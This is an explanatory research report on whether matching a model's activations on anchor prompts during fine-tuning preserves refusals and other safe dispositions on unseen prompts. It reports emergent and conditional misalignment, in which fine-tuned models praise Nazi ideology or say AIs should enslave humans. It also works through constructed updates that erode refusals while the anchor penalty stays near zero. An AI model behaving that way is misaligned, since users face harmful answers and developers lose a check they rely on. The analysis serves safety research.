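# Whether matching a model's activations on sample prompts preserves its dispositions on other prompts

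## What an activation anchor is and what is disputed about it

An activation anchor is a term that a developer adds to a language model's training objective to keep the model's internal activations close to those of a reference model, a frozen earlier version that the developer already trusts. The penalty grows with the distance between the two models' activations on a finite set of inputs, called anchor prompts. An output anchor instead penalizes differences between the two models' predictions of the next word. Training a model for one purpose can disturb behavior it learned for another, and both kinds of anchor are meant to prevent this.

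Some researchers expect an activation anchor to protect behaviour on prompts outside the anchor set better than an output anchor can, because it constrains how the model arrives at an answer. Others reply that activations, like outputs, match only on the sampled inputs.

### A medical assistant that should keep refusing

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Suppose a company fine-tunes a general assistant on several thousand medical questions with good answers. Earlier training taught the assistant to refuse harmful requests, and the company wants it to keep doing so. Refusing is a disposition, a stable tendency to behave a certain way across many situations. But the medical data contains no harmful requests, so the ordinary training objective doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse them.

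Medical fine-tuning can erode a model's refusals, but whether it does depends on the data, the starting model and the test. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk medical queries, reports that unsafe responses rose in four of five fine-tuned models, by only 2.9 percentage points in one and by 59.6 in the worst case, UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth, Aloe-Beta, improved by 35.8 points. Its developers had put safety examples into the medical data, but its base model also had a lot of room to improve, since it answered unsafely 59.7% of the time. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports the opposite for the models it calls UltraMedical and Aloe, with the first becoming safer and the second less safe.

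### From prompt to next word

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token position a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to each vector, partly using information from earlier positions, and adds the update to that vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, and "activations" here means residual-stream vectors.

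The final hidden state, $h$, is the vector at a position after the last layer and a normalization step. The model gives each candidate token $z$ the score $h^\top w_z$, where $w_z$ is a vector belonging to that token (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Anchor*). A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. The model picks a token, appends it and repeats the process. Whether the assistant refuses therefore depends heavily, at the first step, on whether $h$ produces higher scores for tokens such as "I cannot" than for tokens that open a compliant answer.

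Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, written $\theta$, to reduce the task loss, which is the negative log-probability of the target answers. Many developers do this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. Switching off the corrections restores the reference model, so comparing the two models' activations for anchoring requires an extra pass through the network but hardly any extra memory.

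### The two penalties

An output anchor needs a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

Suppose that after a harmful request the reference model puts 90% on a token that opens a refusal and 10% on one that opens an answer, while the fine-tuned model puts 50% on each. The KL divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, about 0.37. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the two distributions gives a different number, though the two values are nearly equal when the distributions are close.

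Write $\theta_0$ for the reference model's weights, $X$ for the set of anchor prompts, $T_x$ for the chosen token positions in prompt $x$, $M$ for the chosen layers, and $h_{\theta,\ell,t}(x)$ for the residual-stream vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The output anchor is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\frac{1}{|T_x|}\sum_{t\in T_x}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{\le t})\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x_{\le t})\big)$$

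and the activation anchor is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\frac{1}{|M|\,|T_x|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\sum_{t\in T_x}\big\|h_{\theta,\ell,t}(x)-h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes drift, the measured change between the trained model and the reference model. If the two models have identical final hidden states at some position, and the token vectors $w_z$ have not changed, their next-token distributions at that position are also identical. Identical distributions do not imply identical activations in earlier layers, because different intermediate vectors can lead to the same output.

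Published versions of the formula differ in which activations they compare and on which prompts. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of penalty, using the fine-tuning examples themselves as anchor prompts. Their activation penalty was LDIFS, the squared L2 distance between the two models' features at several layers. For features, they used the residual stream at every token position in every fifth layer. Lu and colleagues compare only the final hidden state at the last token, on eight harmful requests kept separate from the fine-tuning data.

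Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use a method closely related to an anchor. They take a request wrapped in text designed to get round a refusal, and train the model to bring its activations closer to those the original model had on the plain request. They average the loss over all layers and over the tokens shared at the end of both prompts. Other methods penalize only part of the movement in activations. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes a penalty on squared displacement along one safety-related direction per layer. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, penalize movement inside a small subspace associated with refusal and leave the rest free for the new task.

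### Why internals might carry further

The argument for anchoring activations is that a model reuses computations across harmful requests instead of having a separate mechanism for each. Requests about explosives, stolen prescriptions and forged documents plausibly pass through many of the same steps for detecting harm and producing a refusal. An output anchor fixes only the final output on the anchor prompts, so training can still change how the model produces it, including through a shortcut that works only on those prompts. An activation anchor across many layers also fixes the intermediate results. The simplest way to preserve all of them is to leave the shared steps unchanged, and then refusals that depend on those steps should survive on prompts outside the sample. Irpan and colleagues call their activation loss "a more mechanistic constraint" for this sort of reason.

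The way fine-tuning damage spreads gives some support to the idea that matching activations on some prompts protects behavior on others. Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples. Attacks then succeeded 69% to 75% of the time on three benchmarks, whose requests ten examples cannot have covered. The activations on harmful prompts became less and less aligned with the directions that mediate refusal in the original model, and those directions also rotated. With the RefusalGuard penalty, computed only on the fine-tuning inputs, attack success stayed at 2% or below. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations on training prompts and evaluation prompts in subspaces with moderate to high overlap. If the harm comes from shifts along shared directions, a penalty that blocks those shifts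 on some prompts ought to help on others.

Irpan and colleagues also tested directly whether a model's activations control its behaviour. They gave Gemma 2 2B questions to which the user had attached a wrong opinion, and replaced the model's activations at every layer and prompt position with those from the same question without the opinion. The model then avoided going along with the user 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Replacing activations at a single layer gave 65%. This is good evidence that controlling more of the computation controls more of the behaviour, but they replaced activations on the same prompts they scored, so the result doesn't show what would happen on unseen prompts.

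A model's outputs and internals are also less separate than the argument suggests. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on mathematics and coding. Changes in refusal correlated (0.81) with changes in the distance between the model's activations on the two contrasting sets of prompts that define its refusal direction. Yet a KL penalty, which constrains only outputs, restored part of that distance. In one model, the distance rose from 87% of its original size to 92% as the penalty grew.

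### The reply, and where the two sides part

Both formulas are averages over $X$, so neither contains a term for a prompt outside $X$. Any protection for such a prompt must come through the weights, which all prompts share. An activation anchor supplies many more numbers per anchor prompt, thousands for each layer and position, but no additional prompts. The next section covers the mathematics of how much a finite sample can determine.

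Sceptics can accept that models reuse computation but argue that fine-tuning may also add to it. In the medical assistant, for example, fine-tuning might leave the old refusal mechanism intact and add a tendency to answer any request formatted as a clinical case. On anchor prompts about explosives, this tendency stays inactive, so the activations match those of the reference model almost perfectly and the penalty is close to zero. The assistant would still answer a harmful request written as a case note. The two sides therefore disagree about whether fine-tuning typically alters computation that the anchor prompts trigger or adds computation that they don't. A separate worry applies even to prompts inside the anchor set, because Lu and colleagues restored harmful behaviour while overall activation drift stayed nearly constant.

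### What counts as carrying over

The standard test case is emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security vulnerabilities. They then asked it a set of selected questions, most of them unrelated to code. The model gave misaligned answers, such as praising Nazi ideology or claiming that AIs should enslave humans, 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The fine-tuned models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, so emergent misalignment differs from loss of refusal, and a test that counts refusals can miss it. It suits this report's question because the training is narrow and the harm appears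 on other kinds of prompts. Results are also sensitive to details of the experiment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes one striking result, near-instant recovery after a few good examples, largely to differences in the length of the training responses.

"Generalizes" can mean three things for an anchor, in rising order of difficulty, and an anchor may pass one test and fail another.

Same-kind prompts are new prompts of the same type as the anchors. If the medical company anchors on some harmful requests, other harmful requests are same-kind prompts. Lu and colleagues tested such prompts by drawing anchors, harmful fine-tuning examples and test requests from separate parts of one collection. Eight anchors reduced the share of harmful responses from 70.7% to 5.7%.

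Unrelated prompts, where emergent misalignment appears, are about topics that neither the anchors nor the new training data cover. For the medical assistant, these might be questions about investments or about what it would do with political power.

Cued prompts carry some feature of the new training data, such as its subject, its format or a turn of phrase. They matter because of conditional misalignment, misaligned behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model never gave a misaligned answer when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the road trip was changed to a fishing trip. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful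 conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. These experiments show that a model can score well on unrelated prompts and badly on cued ones. They used no anchors, so they leave open whether an anchor would do better than changing the training data.

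### Holding the new learning equal

Any penalty can eliminate drift if $\lambda$ is large enough, because the model then stops changing, so it keeps its refusals but learns no medicine. Comparing two anchors by drift alone therefore favours whichever one the experimenter weighted more strongly. Comparing their values of $\lambda$ doesn't show which that is, because the penalties come in different units. Lu and colleagues use 50, Kaczér and colleagues use 1.0 for LDIFS and 0.1 for KL, and Irpan and colleagues use 0.0001.

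Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly bad medical advice, which produced misaligned answers to 19.75% of general questions. The KL penalty cut that to 1.58%. It also cut misaligned answers to medical questions, which the data was teaching the model to give, from 51.73% to 35.77%, so some of the apparent protection may just reflect weaker learning. On a synthetic algebra task that swapped the meanings of the symbols for plus, minus, times and divide, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the KL-penalized model stayed at 0% or 1%. This is roughly what one should expect when the anchor prompts are the training examples, because the task requires new outputs on the same inputs where the KL term penalizes them. The same penalty did no harm on a Faroese question-answering task (44.55% with it, 41.60% without), so the harm depends on how far the task departs from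 what the model already does.

A fair test involves training models with each kind of anchor at several values of $\lambda$, measuring both success on the new task and behaviour on the test prompts, and comparing the anchors at settings where the models learned the new task equally well. For the medical assistant, this means counting refusals in models with equal accuracy on held-out medical questions. In emergent-misalignment experiments the new task is itself harmful, so equal learning means an equal rate of bad advice within the training domain. Behaviour also needs to be measured as well as drift. Elcock and colleagues found that the changes from ordinary fine-tuning were improvements about as often as losses, and that a stronger KL penalty pulled both back towards the reference model.

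## What matching on a finite sample fixes mathematically

An activation anchor preserves a model's behavior on prompts outside the sample only to the extent that matching activations on the sample determines the model's weights. The best case is a single linear layer, where matching on enough inputs determines every weight.

### One linear layer, matched exactly

A linear layer multiplies its input vector $h$ by a matrix of weights. Transformers contain many such matrices, both in attention, which moves information between token positions, and in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every position separately. Let $W_0$ be one of these matrices in the reference model and $W$ the same matrix after fine-tuning. Collect the vectors that the anchor prompts feed into it as the columns of a matrix $H$, with $d$ rows (the length of each vector) and $n$ columns. Assume for now that both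 models feed the layer the same inputs. If the activation anchor holds exactly, then

$$WH = W_0H, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (W-W_0)H = 0.$$

The difference $D = W - W_0$ sends every column of $H$ to zero, so it also sends every weighted sum of the columns to zero. These sums make up the span of the anchors. If the span is the whole $d$-dimensional space, $D$ must be zero, and the layer agrees with the reference on every input, including those nobody sampled. This requires $d$ anchors, none of them a weighted sum of the others. With fewer, $D$ can take any value on directions perpendicular to the span while the penalty stays at zero.

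Phuong and Lampert (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* that a linear student classifier that starts from zero weights and learns from a teacher's output probabilities recovers the teacher's weights exactly once it has at least $d$ examples. With fewer, it recovers only their projection onto the span of the training inputs, because every gradient step for a linear model is a weighted sum of those inputs. According to *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026), training moves a student that starts from other weights by the projection of the teacher–student gap onto the same span.

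Fine-tuning starts at the reference weights, which makes anchoring more likely to work. An input direction absent from both the anchors and the new task data receives no gradient, so the layer keeps its old response there even without a penalty. The directions at risk are those present in the new data but absent from the anchors. For the medical assistant, these would be features of case notes rather than, say, legal contracts. This holds exactly only for plain gradient descent on the full matrix. Adam, a common optimizer, rescales each weight's gradient separately, and LoRA passes the inputs through a matrix with random starting values, so both can change the layer's response outside the span of the training inputs.

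Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* that constraining activations on reference data still allows arbitrary drift on unseen inputs. They split the change in a layer's output into a part from the changed input and a part from the changed weights, roughly $W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0$, and reason that the constraint keeps $\Delta h$ near zero on the reference data but leaves $\Delta W$ unbounded. This is true if the constraint matches only the layer's input. If it also matches the layer's output, it forces $\Delta W\,h_0$ towards zero, and the weights remain free only in directions that the reference data doesn't cover.

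### Approximate matching and rare directions

Training with a penalty leaves some error. Write $E = (W-W_0)H$ and suppose its norm, the square root of the summed squared errors over all anchors, is at most $e$. Take an unseen input $h$ inside the span and write it as a weighted sum of anchors, $h = Hc$. Then $(W-W_0)h = Ec$, whose length is at most $e\|c\|$. Several choices of $c$ may produce the same $h$. The shortest is $c = H^\top(HH^\top)^{-1}h$ when the anchors span the space, and substituting it gives

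$$\|(W-W_0)h\| \;\le\; e\,\sqrt{h^\top (HH^\top)^{-1} h}.$$

The square root measures how large a combination of anchors it takes to build $h$. It becomes easier to read along the eigenvectors $v_i$ of $HH^\top$, which are perpendicular directions in the input space. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the sum of the anchors' squared components along $v_i$, and

$$h^\top (HH^\top)^{-1} h = \sum_i \frac{(v_i^\top h)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

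A unit-length input has a factor of 0.1 if the anchors' squared components along its direction add up to 100, and a factor of 10 if they add up to 0.01. Matching therefore gives weak protection along directions that are rare or faint among the anchors.

Adding more anchors of the same kind tightens this bound less than the formula might seem to imply, because the actual penalty is an average. If the average squared error per anchor is $\delta^2$, then $e = \delta\sqrt{n}$ and the bound becomes $\delta\sqrt{h^\top C^{-1}h}$, where $C = HH^\top/n$. Adding a thousand explicit harmful requests to a set that already consists mostly of them hardly changes $C$, so at the same average error the bound for a case note stays about the same.

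The bound cannot be improved without assumptions about how training behaves, because for every $h$ some weight change reaches the bound exactly. One such change is a multiple of $u\,h^\top(HH^\top)^{-1}$, where $u$ is any unit vector. This matrix has rank 1, meaning it is a single column times a single row, as is the smallest possible LoRA update.

A two-feature version of the medical assistant shows the effect. Suppose a layer receives one number for how harmful a request looks and another for how much the text resembles a case note. The reference layer copies both numbers ($W_0$ is the identity matrix), and later layers refuse when the first output is near 1. The anchor set has 100 explicit harmful requests, each with features $(1, 0)$, and one harmless prompt with a faint clinical flavour, $(0, 0.1)$. Then

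$$HH^\top = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

Fine-tuning now adds a rank-1 LoRA update $ba^\top$, where the row $a^\top = (0, 1)$ determines which inputs it responds to and the column $b = (-1, 0)^\top$ determines what it adds. The update subtracts the case-note feature from the harm feature. It changes nothing on the 100 explicit requests and causes an error of 0.1 on the remaining anchor, so $e = 0.1$.

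| Unseen input | Features | Factor | Largest change allowed | Actual change | Harm output, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit harmful request | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1, then 1 |
| Harmless case note | (0, 1) | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0, then −1 |
| Harmful case note | (1, 1) | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1, then 0 |

The assistant no longer refuses harmful case notes, but the average squared error over the 101 anchors is only about 0.0001. An update of the same size that responded to the harm feature would have produced an average of 0.99. Without the one faintly clinical anchor, the penalty would be exactly zero and no bound would apply to case notes.

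Real activations are less lopsided, at least in large samples. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million activation vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B on general text. After subtracting the mean and dropping extreme outliers, they computed the singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues above. In the residual stream, every singular value exceeded 1% of the largest. The factor along a direction is one over its singular value, so the factor for the worst-covered direction is less than 100 times the factor for the best-covered one. That is still a wide range. An anchor that compares one token position on eight prompts gives only eight vectors per compared layer, rather than 10 million, and they span at most eight of the model's 4,096 dimensions. Comparing every position gives one vector per token,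 but neighbouring tokens may add little new information.

Eight anchors were nevertheless enough for Lu and colleagues, perhaps because their test prompts were of the same kind as the anchors. The bound requires only that a new input lie along directions the anchors cover well.

### Neurons that no anchor activates

The span result fails once a layer is nonlinear. For example, a ReLU neuron computes $\max(0,\, w^\top x + b)$. If $w^\top x + b$ is below zero on every anchor, the neuron outputs zero on all of them, and it still does after moderate changes to its incoming weights $w$. Its outgoing weights, which determine what its output adds to the residual stream, can change by any amount without affecting the activations on the anchors, because they multiply zero there.

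Take the same two features, with an explicit harmful request $(1,0)$ and a harmless case note $(0,1)$ as anchors. The reference model has a neuron with incoming weights $(0.8, 0.8)$, a bias of $-1.5$ and no effect on the harm feature. Before the ReLU it computes $-0.7$ on both anchors, so it outputs zero. On a harmful-looking case note $(1,1)$ it outputs $0.1$. Suppose the medical data includes legitimate case notes about lethal doses, which look harmful and activate this neuron. Training could raise the incoming weights to $(1,1)$ and set the outgoing weight into the harm feature to $-2$. The neuron then computes $-0.5$ on both anchors and still outputs zero, but on $(1,1)$ it outputs $0.5$, which subtracts 1 from the harm feature and switches off the refusal. The trained model still matches the reference exactly on both anchors, even though they span the input space, because neither anchor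 combines the two features.

Comparing the values before the ReLU would reveal part of this change, since $-0.5$ differs from $-0.7$. With the bias held fixed, this comparison would determine both incoming weights but not the outgoing weight. A penalty on the residual stream doesn't include these values, because the MLP computes them internally.

Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, worked out when a finite sample of outputs determines a deep ReLU network's weights. They write each output as a sum over paths through the network. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active, and zero otherwise. If a neuron is inactive on the whole sample, every path through it contributes zero, so the outputs contain no information about its weights. For the other neurons, they test the rank of the matrix of derivatives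 of the sampled outputs with respect to the weights. If the rank equals the number of free parameters, no other nearby weights give the same outputs, apart from rescalings that never affect the function. This requires at least as many output numbers as free parameters.

Activation anchors can reduce the number of sampled inputs needed to fix a network's parameters. A small network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 5 outputs has 305 free parameters, not counting rescalings. Each sampled input gives 5 output numbers, so fixing them from outputs alone takes at least 61 sampled inputs. If the hidden activations match too, each layer becomes a separate problem. A hidden neuron has 11 parameters (ten weights and a bias) and each output has 21, so 21 well-chosen sampled inputs could be enough. Each hidden neuron must still be active on at least 11 of them.

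These results also apply only to weights close to the original ones. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) proves uniqueness among all weight settings, but only when the two networks agree throughout a region with an interior, and a finite sample has no interior.

Most current language models don't use ReLU. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used MLP of the gated type in modern models, including Qwen3 and Llama-3, is SwiGLU:

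$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(xW_{\text{up}} \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})\big)W_{\text{down}}, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. SiLU is small for strongly negative inputs but not zero. If the example used SiLU instead of ReLU and left out the other branch, the trained neuron would add about 0.38 to the harm feature on both anchors, which would increase the penalty. If the neuron's input to SiLU were $-10$ on the anchors instead of $-0.5$, it would add only about 0.001. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes modern models as effectively sparse even though none of their activations are strictly zero. Matching activations therefore still constrains a quiet neuron, but only weakly.

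The number of such neurons depends on the sample. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and diverse collection of text. These neurons may be unable to activate, or they may respond only to patterns too rare to appear in that text. *Sharing Matters* (2024) is more reassuring, since fewer than 10% of the neurons it classed as non-activated stayed inactive across all examples of a fact-probing task. A varied anchor set should therefore activate many of the neurons that are inactive on a single prompt, but it would still miss those that respond only to something the set lacks.

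### Changes that cancel inside the residual stream

Attention and the MLP both add their updates to the residual stream. If $r_\ell$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, then

$$r_{\ell+1} = r_\ell + A_\ell + M_\ell,$$

where $A_\ell$ is what attention adds and $M_\ell$ is what the MLP adds. An anchor that matches $r_\ell$ and $r_{\ell+1}$ fixes the sum $A_\ell + M_\ell$ on the anchor prompts, but not the two parts.

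Suppose every anchor prompt ends in a question mark. After fine-tuning, attention adds 1 to the harm feature whenever the prompt contains a question mark, and the MLP subtracts 1 on every prompt. The two changes cancel on all the anchors, so the penalty is zero. On a harmful case note without a question mark, only the subtraction remains, and the harm feature falls from 1 to 0. The penalty doesn't rule out this arrangement, though nothing in training pushes the model toward it.

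Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the MLP is capable of such cancellation. They measured effective rank, a count of the directions that activations occupy, weighted by how evenly the activations spread over them. It was about 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs, so the MLP can write to most directions that attention can. Comparing $A_\ell$ and $M_\ell$ separately would detect the cancellation. Comparing only every fifth layer, as in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, allows more cancellation, because matching then fixes only the sum of the ten updates between one comparison and the next.

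### Why a useful anchor is loose

An exact match on anchors that span the input space gives $W = W_0$, so the layer can't change. For the model to learn anything new, the developer has to leave some input directions uncovered by the anchors or tolerate some error on the directions they cover.

How the error distributes itself follows from a short calculation. Along one input direction, let $r$ be the change in the layer's response and $t$ the change that would suit the new task best. Let the task loss be $\tfrac{a}{2}(r-t)^2$ and the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}s\,r^2$, where $s$ is the anchors' average squared component in that direction. The total is smallest at

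$$r = \frac{a}{a+\lambda s}\,t.$$

With $a = \lambda = 1$, the layer learns half of the desired change along a common direction ($s = 1$) and 99% of it along a rare one ($s = 0.01$). Raising $\lambda$ to 100 reduces these shares to 1% and 50%. With a small $\lambda$, the layer therefore learns most easily along directions that are rare in the anchor data. This is one way harmful behaviour can return while measured drift stays small, as it did for Lu and colleagues.

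The same dilemma arose earlier in continual learning, which trains one network on a series of tasks. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) shows that a deep network's outputs on old data stay the same if every layer's update lies in the null space of that layer's old inputs, meaning the directions perpendicular to all of them, but notes that such directions may not exist in practice. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) says it is unrealistic to expect an exact null space. Methods therefore approximate it, so updates again interfere with the old tasks.

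*Learning in the Null Space* (2026) approximates the null space of each layer's inputs using the directions with the smallest singular values, and confines LoRA-style updates to those directions. It reports competitive performance with little forgetting on three benchmarks. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) applies the same algebra to language models, projecting adapter updates so that activations on harmful prompts stay the same. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) instead uses it to protect general abilities while training the model to be safer.

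Peng and colleagues combine a projection of this kind with an activation penalty. They record the inputs $H$ to an MLP matrix on harmful prompts that the model refuses, then project every weight update onto the eigenvectors of $HH^\top$ whose eigenvalues fall below a threshold. The activation penalty covers only selected features, which a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits activations into many components, few active at once) extracts from the residual stream. Averaged over three fine-tuning tasks on Llama-2-7B, the share of unsafe responses to unseen malicious prompts was 10.81% with both constraints and 52.45% with neither. Task accuracy was almost the same, at 85.12% with both and 85.04% with neither. Each constraint alone also reduced unsafe responses, but by less than the two together.

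The dilemma is therefore milder in practice than in the algebra, because harmful prompts leave enough little-used directions for tasks such as sentiment classification and school mathematics. But Peng and colleagues tested mainly explicit harmful requests, the kind they had used to build the projection. In the two-feature example, any threshold between 0.01 and 100 would leave the rank-1 update unchanged, because the case-note direction is the one along which the projection allows changes.

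### What matching outputs already fixes

An activation anchor is worth its extra cost only if it constrains something that an output anchor leaves free. At the final hidden state there is little left to constrain. Let $U$ be the unembedding matrix, whose rows are the token vectors $w_z$, so that the scores (logits) are $Uh$. Softmax gives two sets of logits the same probabilities only if they differ by the same constant for every token. If the trained model has final hidden state $h'$ and the reference has $h$, equal distributions therefore mean

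$$U(h'-h) = c\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Assume that fine-tuning leaves $U$ frozen and that $U$ has full column rank, so that no nonzero change in $h$ leaves all logits unchanged. Then $h'$ equals $h$ up to a shift of all logits, and this remaining freedom exists only if some direction of $h$ raises every logit equally.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use this link in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. They take the logarithm of each token's probability relative to that of one chosen token. This removes the common shift and leaves a linear function of the final hidden state. For a hidden state with $D$ numbers, $D+1$ probabilities are enough in principle. They got better results from $D+100$ randomly chosen tokens, probably because some token vectors are close to weighted sums of others.

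If fine-tuning also changes the unembedding matrix, matching output distributions constrains the hidden states less. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) review a theorem that if two models have equal output distributions on all inputs, their final hidden states match up to an invertible linear map. They then prove that nearly equal distributions don't guarantee even an approximate linear match. Their construction permutes the token vectors and makes them ever longer, so that the KL divergence between the two models goes to zero while their hidden states stay far from any linear match. Freezing the unembedding matrix rules out this construction. They also found the effect in practice, where some image classifiers that they trained separately performed similarly well but had substantially different representations.

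Even with a frozen matrix, a small KL divergence permits sizeable changes in the hidden state, because KL weights changes by token probability. Consider two tokens, and raise by $\Delta$ the logit of the one that has probability $p$ in the reference model. The divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln\!\big(1-p+p\,e^{\Delta}\big) - p\,\Delta .$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 2$, the KL divergence is 0.43 nats (using natural logarithms). For $p = 0.001$ and the same $\Delta$, it is 0.004 nats, about a hundredth as much. The smallest change in the hidden state that moves the two logits apart by 2 is the same in both cases, so a squared-distance penalty on $h$ would be the same too.

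The same change to a model can barely affect its output on one prompt and greatly affect it on another. Suppose that on an anchor prompt about explosives, the reference model gives a compliant opening a probability of 0.001. If fine-tuning raises that opening's logit by 2, the probability grows to only 0.007. The same shift on a borderline request would raise compliance from 50% to 88%. An output anchor on the explosives prompt barely penalizes this shift, whereas an activation anchor on the final hidden state does penalize it. The difference comes from the distance measure rather than from using activations, since a developer could get much the same protection from outputs alone by penalizing squared differences between logits. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between output distributions and prove that closeness in it does guarantee similar representations.

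An activation anchor thus adds information mainly at earlier layers, where it can add a lot. *FishBack* (2026) measured how strongly the output distribution of GPT-2 Small responds to small shifts in its 768-dimensional activations, in 100 contexts per layer. At layer 11, near the end, the effective rank of this response was 17% of the dimension, or about 130 directions. At layer 3 it was 2.4%, or about 18. (These percentages use eigenvalues instead of singular values, so they aren't directly comparable to Wang and colleagues'.) In any one context, early-layer activations can therefore shift along most directions with little effect on the output. The output may be sensitive to different directions in different contexts, so many output anchors together constrain the activations more than one does.

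Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested middle layers more directly. They added steering vectors, which push a model's text towards a trait such as politeness, then repeated the test with a random perpendicular vector of length 1 also added. The average difference in trait scores was 0.12 standard deviations for a Llama model and 0.13 for a Qwen model, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. A vector of length 1 may be small compared with the activations, so the test is weaker evidence about drift as large as fine-tuning can cause.

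Neither result shows whether the extra constraint is useful. A shift in early-layer activations that has no effect on the output for one prompt may change the answer to another. In that case, matching early-layer activations on the first prompt protects the answer to the second. If the shift affects no prompt that matters, the penalty only restricts what the model can learn.

### Constraining a neighbourhood of each anchor

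A developer can get more out of each anchor by matching derivatives as well as values. Let $g(x)$ be the difference between the two models' activations at input $x$, and let $J_g(x)$ be its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every activation with respect to every input number. Near an anchor,

$$g(x+\varepsilon) \approx g(x) + J_g(x)\,\varepsilon .$$

If the difference $g$ and its Jacobian $J_g$ are both zero at the anchor, $g$ grows only with the square of the distance from it. For a linear layer, $J_g = W - W_0$, so matching derivatives at a single anchor would force $W = W_0$ and leave nothing to learn.

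*Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) introduced this idea for training one network to imitate another and reports that it improves the imitation. It also points out that full Jacobians are expensive when there are many outputs. From one 4,096-dimensional activation vector to another, a Jacobian has nearly 17 million entries. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) offers a cheaper route by showing that matching Jacobians is equivalent to ordinary output matching on inputs with added noise. For small random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, leaving out curvature,

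$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x+\varepsilon)\|^2 \approx \|g(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2\|J_g(x)\|^2 .$$

Text comes in discrete tokens, so a language-model version would add the noise to the token vectors or to activations. In a linear layer, the noise adds $\sigma^2$ to every eigenvalue of $C$, so no direction is completely rare any more. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the penalty on the rank-1 update in the medical example rises from 0.0001 to 0.0101. The added term penalizes the size of the weight change, and it applies equally to directions that no real prompt uses. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) raises the related objection that in high dimensions most random noise is uninformative, because it points away from anything realistic data would contain. That paper instead uses the teacher's Jacobian to choose the noise directions.

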